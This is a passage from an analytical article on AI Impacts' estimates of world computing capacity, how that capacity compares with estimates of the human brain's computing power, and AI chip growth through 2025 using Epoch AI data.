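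The researchers still estimated GPU capacity from spending, but they fixed several weaknesses of the 2016 version. They counted only spending on GPUs, not on all hardware, and used separate spending and price figures for each year. The 2016 version had applied one price and one year's spending to three years of purchases. The spending figures came from market research firms, whose methods are mostly behind paywalls, and the prices came from trend lines through a large set of GPUs. For each year, the researchers multiplied spending by the single-precision speed a dollar bought, then by the share of that year's GPUs that should still be working.

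The last step replaces the fixed three-year lifetime. In the main estimate, GPUs last six years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half, so they drop out of the stock gradually. The researchers called their lifetime estimates "highly speculative" because the six-year average came from anecdotes. Their low estimate uses an average of three years, based on a study of the Titan supercomputer's GPUs, and their high estimate assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. The low and high estimates also use different trends for prices and market size.

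TPUs make up less than 1% of the total. Google had said that its Oklahoma data centre had 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s of TPU capacity. AI Impacts guessed the capacity of the other six data centres with TPUs and arrived at 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This figure is for a 16-bit format, which the researchers thought close enough to single precision to add to the GPU figure.

To check the total, they compared it with the computing Google used to train PaLM, a large language model. By their estimate, the 64-day training run used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity, which they found plausible. This check is weak because a total several times higher or lower would have seemed just as plausible.

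In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the analysis did not distinguish typical from maximum performance, and that its figures were probably maximums. The group had earlier thought that such maximums could be up to ten times too high. If they were ten times too high, GPUs and TPUs could sustain only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s on real programs in early 2023.

Although the count is for a later year and leaves out CPUs, it is further evidence against Naik's range. Its high estimate for 2023, which assumes that GPUs run at peak speed and that none since 2010 have broken down, is still below the 10^22 FLOP/s that Naik gave as his minimum for 2014.

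## Conversion into human brains, and growth since 2015

AI Impacts also expressed its 2015 range as a number of human brains, using a single division:

brain equivalents = computing capacity ÷ FLOP/s needed to match one brain

AI Impacts used published estimates of the human brain's computing capacity that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The highest is more than 300 billion times the lowest, whereas the top of the range for the world's computers is only 7.5 times the bottom. The number of brains equivalent to the world's computers therefore depends almost entirely on which brain estimate is used.

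### Where the brain estimates come from

The median and the highest figure both match estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on simulating a brain in software. The source of the lowest figure is less clear. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held thought three levels of detail most plausible:

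- 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate the brain as a network of neurons that send each other pulses
- 10^22 FLOP/s to simulate the electrical behaviour of the cells in more detail
- 10^25 FLOP/s to simulate the cells' chemistry as well

Other methods give lower figures. The engineer Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that the brain's basic functions need less than 10^15 FLOP/s. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs at 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a network. Supercomputers achieve about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, so a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

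The group now gives a still wider range for the brain, 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, but it hasn't substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, went into the question much more deeply. He consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

- adding up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
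- scaling up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina
- working out a maximum from the brain's energy use and the physical minimum energy that computation requires
- using the rate at which the brain moves information around, which he discussed only briefly

He gave most weight to the first method, which suggested 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

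AI Impacts' median is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, partly because they measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain, while Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match its abilities, which a program could do without copying every neuron. His question is closer to what most people want to know when they ask how many minds the world's computers could run. But he isn't a neuroscientist, and he warned that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures.

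Hilbert and López had made a simpler comparison for 2007. They calculated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out as many instructions per second as 64 people's brains could produce nerve impulses. This works out to a maximum of 10^17 impulses per second per person. By the same measure, these computers had equalled one brain in 1999. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show how much computing could replace a brain, because an impulse isn't an instruction and neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate.

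### The number of minds in 2015

The table applies these figures to both ends of AI Impacts' range.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Brains at 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, lowest | 3 × 10^13 | 6.7 million | 50 million |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 200,000 | 1.5 million |
| Hilbert and López, nerve impulses | 10^17 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| AI Impacts, median | 10^18 | 200 | 1,500 |
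| AI Impacts, highest | 10^25 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

AI Impacts published the results for its median, 200–1,500 minds, and for the most favourable case, 50 million. The median would have added at most 0.00002% to the number of minds in the world, and the most favourable case about 1%. The 2,000 in the third row is far above Hilbert and López's 64 people because the lower end of AI Impacts' range includes GPUs and other application-specific chips, which Hilbert and López left out of their comparison.

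AI Impacts estimated how many minds there would be if people could direct all the world's computing capacity at running minds about as efficient as human ones. Nobody could have pooled the hardware that way in 2015. At 10^18 FLOP/s, a single mind would have needed about 64 million ordinary PCs (at 15.7 GFLOP/s each), all exchanging data fast enough to work as one machine. Even the 500 fastest supercomputers together, at 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, would have been too slow for one such mind. Pooling is much less of a problem under Carlsmith's figure, because those supercomputers would have had enough speed for about 420 minds.

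Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory, and must move data quickly enough, to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith assumed that it would meet both requirements, but this is often untrue. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

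The assumption about software is even more demanding. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, enough for 400 brains by Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody had software that could run even one human-level mind on it. Creating the software also takes computation. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. But software could also be more efficient than the brain, in which case the same hardware could run more minds than the table shows.

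### When computers would match all human brains

A chart by AI Impacts projects the number of brain equivalents into the future. Most of its lines assume that computing capacity grows by 25% a year, the fastest growth since 2007 that the group's own range allowed. Others assume 86%, the rate Hilbert and López found for application-specific chips. The caption swaps two labels, giving "high" world hardware as 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and "low" as 1.5 × 10^21. At 25% growth, capacity would take about nine years to rise from the smaller figure to the larger.

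The time until computers match all human brains is

years = ln(population × FLOP/s per brain ÷ capacity in 2015) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

The following dates are based on a constant population of 7.5 billion and growth from the end of 2015. The earlier date in each pair is calculated from the high end of AI Impacts' range and the later one from the low end.

| FLOP/s per brain | Capacity needed | 25% growth | 86% growth |
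|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s | 2038–2047 | 2024–2027 |
| 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s | 2054–2063 | 2029–2032 |
| 10^18 | 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP/s | 2085–2094 | 2040–2044 |
| 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^34 FLOP/s | 2157–2166 | 2066–2070 |

Raising the estimate of a brain's computing capacity a thousandfold delays the date by 31 years at 25% annual growth, but by only 11 years at 86%. With AI Impacts' median estimate for the brain, the two growth rates give dates about 50 years apart.

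Some people have used dates like these to argue that artificial sentience could matter enormously. If computing capacity is a reasonable proxy for the amount of welfare in the world, most welfare might eventually be in machines. But the dates only indicate when there would be enough hardware. People may use that hardware for things that involve no minds, and the calculation isn't evidence about whether software can feel anything.

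### Ten years of growth

At 25% a year, the world's computing capacity would grow 9.3-fold in ten years, reaching 1.9 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. At 86% a year, it would grow almost 500-fold, to between 9.9 × 10^22 and 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

The best recent data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They cover only AI chips, so they can show that 25% was too low, but not that it was too high. Epoch's unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the researchers divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips sold. They do not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* limits the count to the main designers' flagship AI chips and excludes gaming GPUs and chips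 for self-driving cars.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the publication date as 8 January 2026, but the Nvidia data behind the figure ended in late October 2025. The newest total, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so perhaps 16 million of these were running, or 12 million if it took six months. (Epoch also estimates that companies had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. That is a count of chips of all speeds, and its closeness to the number of H100-equivalents is a coincidence.)

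Converting these totals into FLOP/s requires choosing a number format. Longterm Wiki equates 4 million H100-equivalents with 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^15 each, which is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, so the 8-bit figure is about 2 × 10^15. The rule fails badly for ordinary single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, because the circuits that make the H100 so fast for AI use shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the chip at only 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in single precision.

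| Number format | One H100 | 15 million H100-equivalents | 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

The single-precision row is probably too high, since Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed and newer chips have improved most at short formats.

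By the end of 2025, AI chips alone had passed the top of the range projected for all computers at 25% annual growth, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, they had nearly three times the capacity at the top of that range. In single precision, they were below the bottom of the range, but this test is inconclusive because it leaves out phones, PCs and games consoles. AI Impacts' 2023 count of GPUs and TPUs, which used single precision, is also consistent with 25% growth. Its total of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s is within the 1.0–7.5 × 10^21 that this rate implies for early 2023.

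Single precision is the fairer basis for measuring growth since 2015, but the shorter formats are more relevant to the number of minds, because AI developers now mostly use them. Few chips in 2015 ran faster with shorter numbers, so the capacity available for AI work was then no higher than AI Impacts' range. It has since grown to at least 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is growth of 30% a year from the high end of the range, or 58% from the low end, before counting any other kind of computer.

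By Carlsmith's central figure, one H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic is fast enough to match one brain, so the chips sold by the end of 2025 come to about 20 million brains, or 20,000 at AI Impacts' median. Pooling is also less far-fetched than it was in 2015, since these chips sit in data centres and a few companies control large numbers of them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic that is 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than the top of AI Impacts' range for the whole world in 2015.

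Industry figures that do not specify a number format are hard to compare with these. The World Economic Forum (2023, since updated) quotes Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, as saying that AI uses 100 zettaflops (10^23 FLOP/s), up from one zettaflop in 2022. That is 2.5 times Epoch's total for the end of 2025 in 8-bit arithmetic and five times the total in 16-bit. Su may have meant an even shorter format or a broader set of chips.

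### The recent growth rate

AI chips are a growing share of the world's computing capacity, so the total's growth increasingly depends on theirs. Epoch AI first estimated that the AI chip capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. On 29 October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, so new capacity doubles every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

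These rates describe new capacity rather than the total stock. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the stock to roughly 50 million by year's end. That would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

If the capacity of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year from there, it would reach 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in about five and a half years, around mid-2032. That would be enough for all human brains by Carlsmith's central figure. The date is at the late end of those for 86% growth and two to three decades earlier than those for 25%.

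Spending is unlikely to rise fast enough to sustain this growth. Epoch expects yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of GWP, and finds that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To keep capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to nearly double every year, reaching around $36 trillion a year by mid-2032, about a third of current GWP. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. If spending stopped rising, purchases of new capacity would grow by only about 30% a year, close to AI Impacts' 25%, although total capacity would grow faster than that for the first few years.
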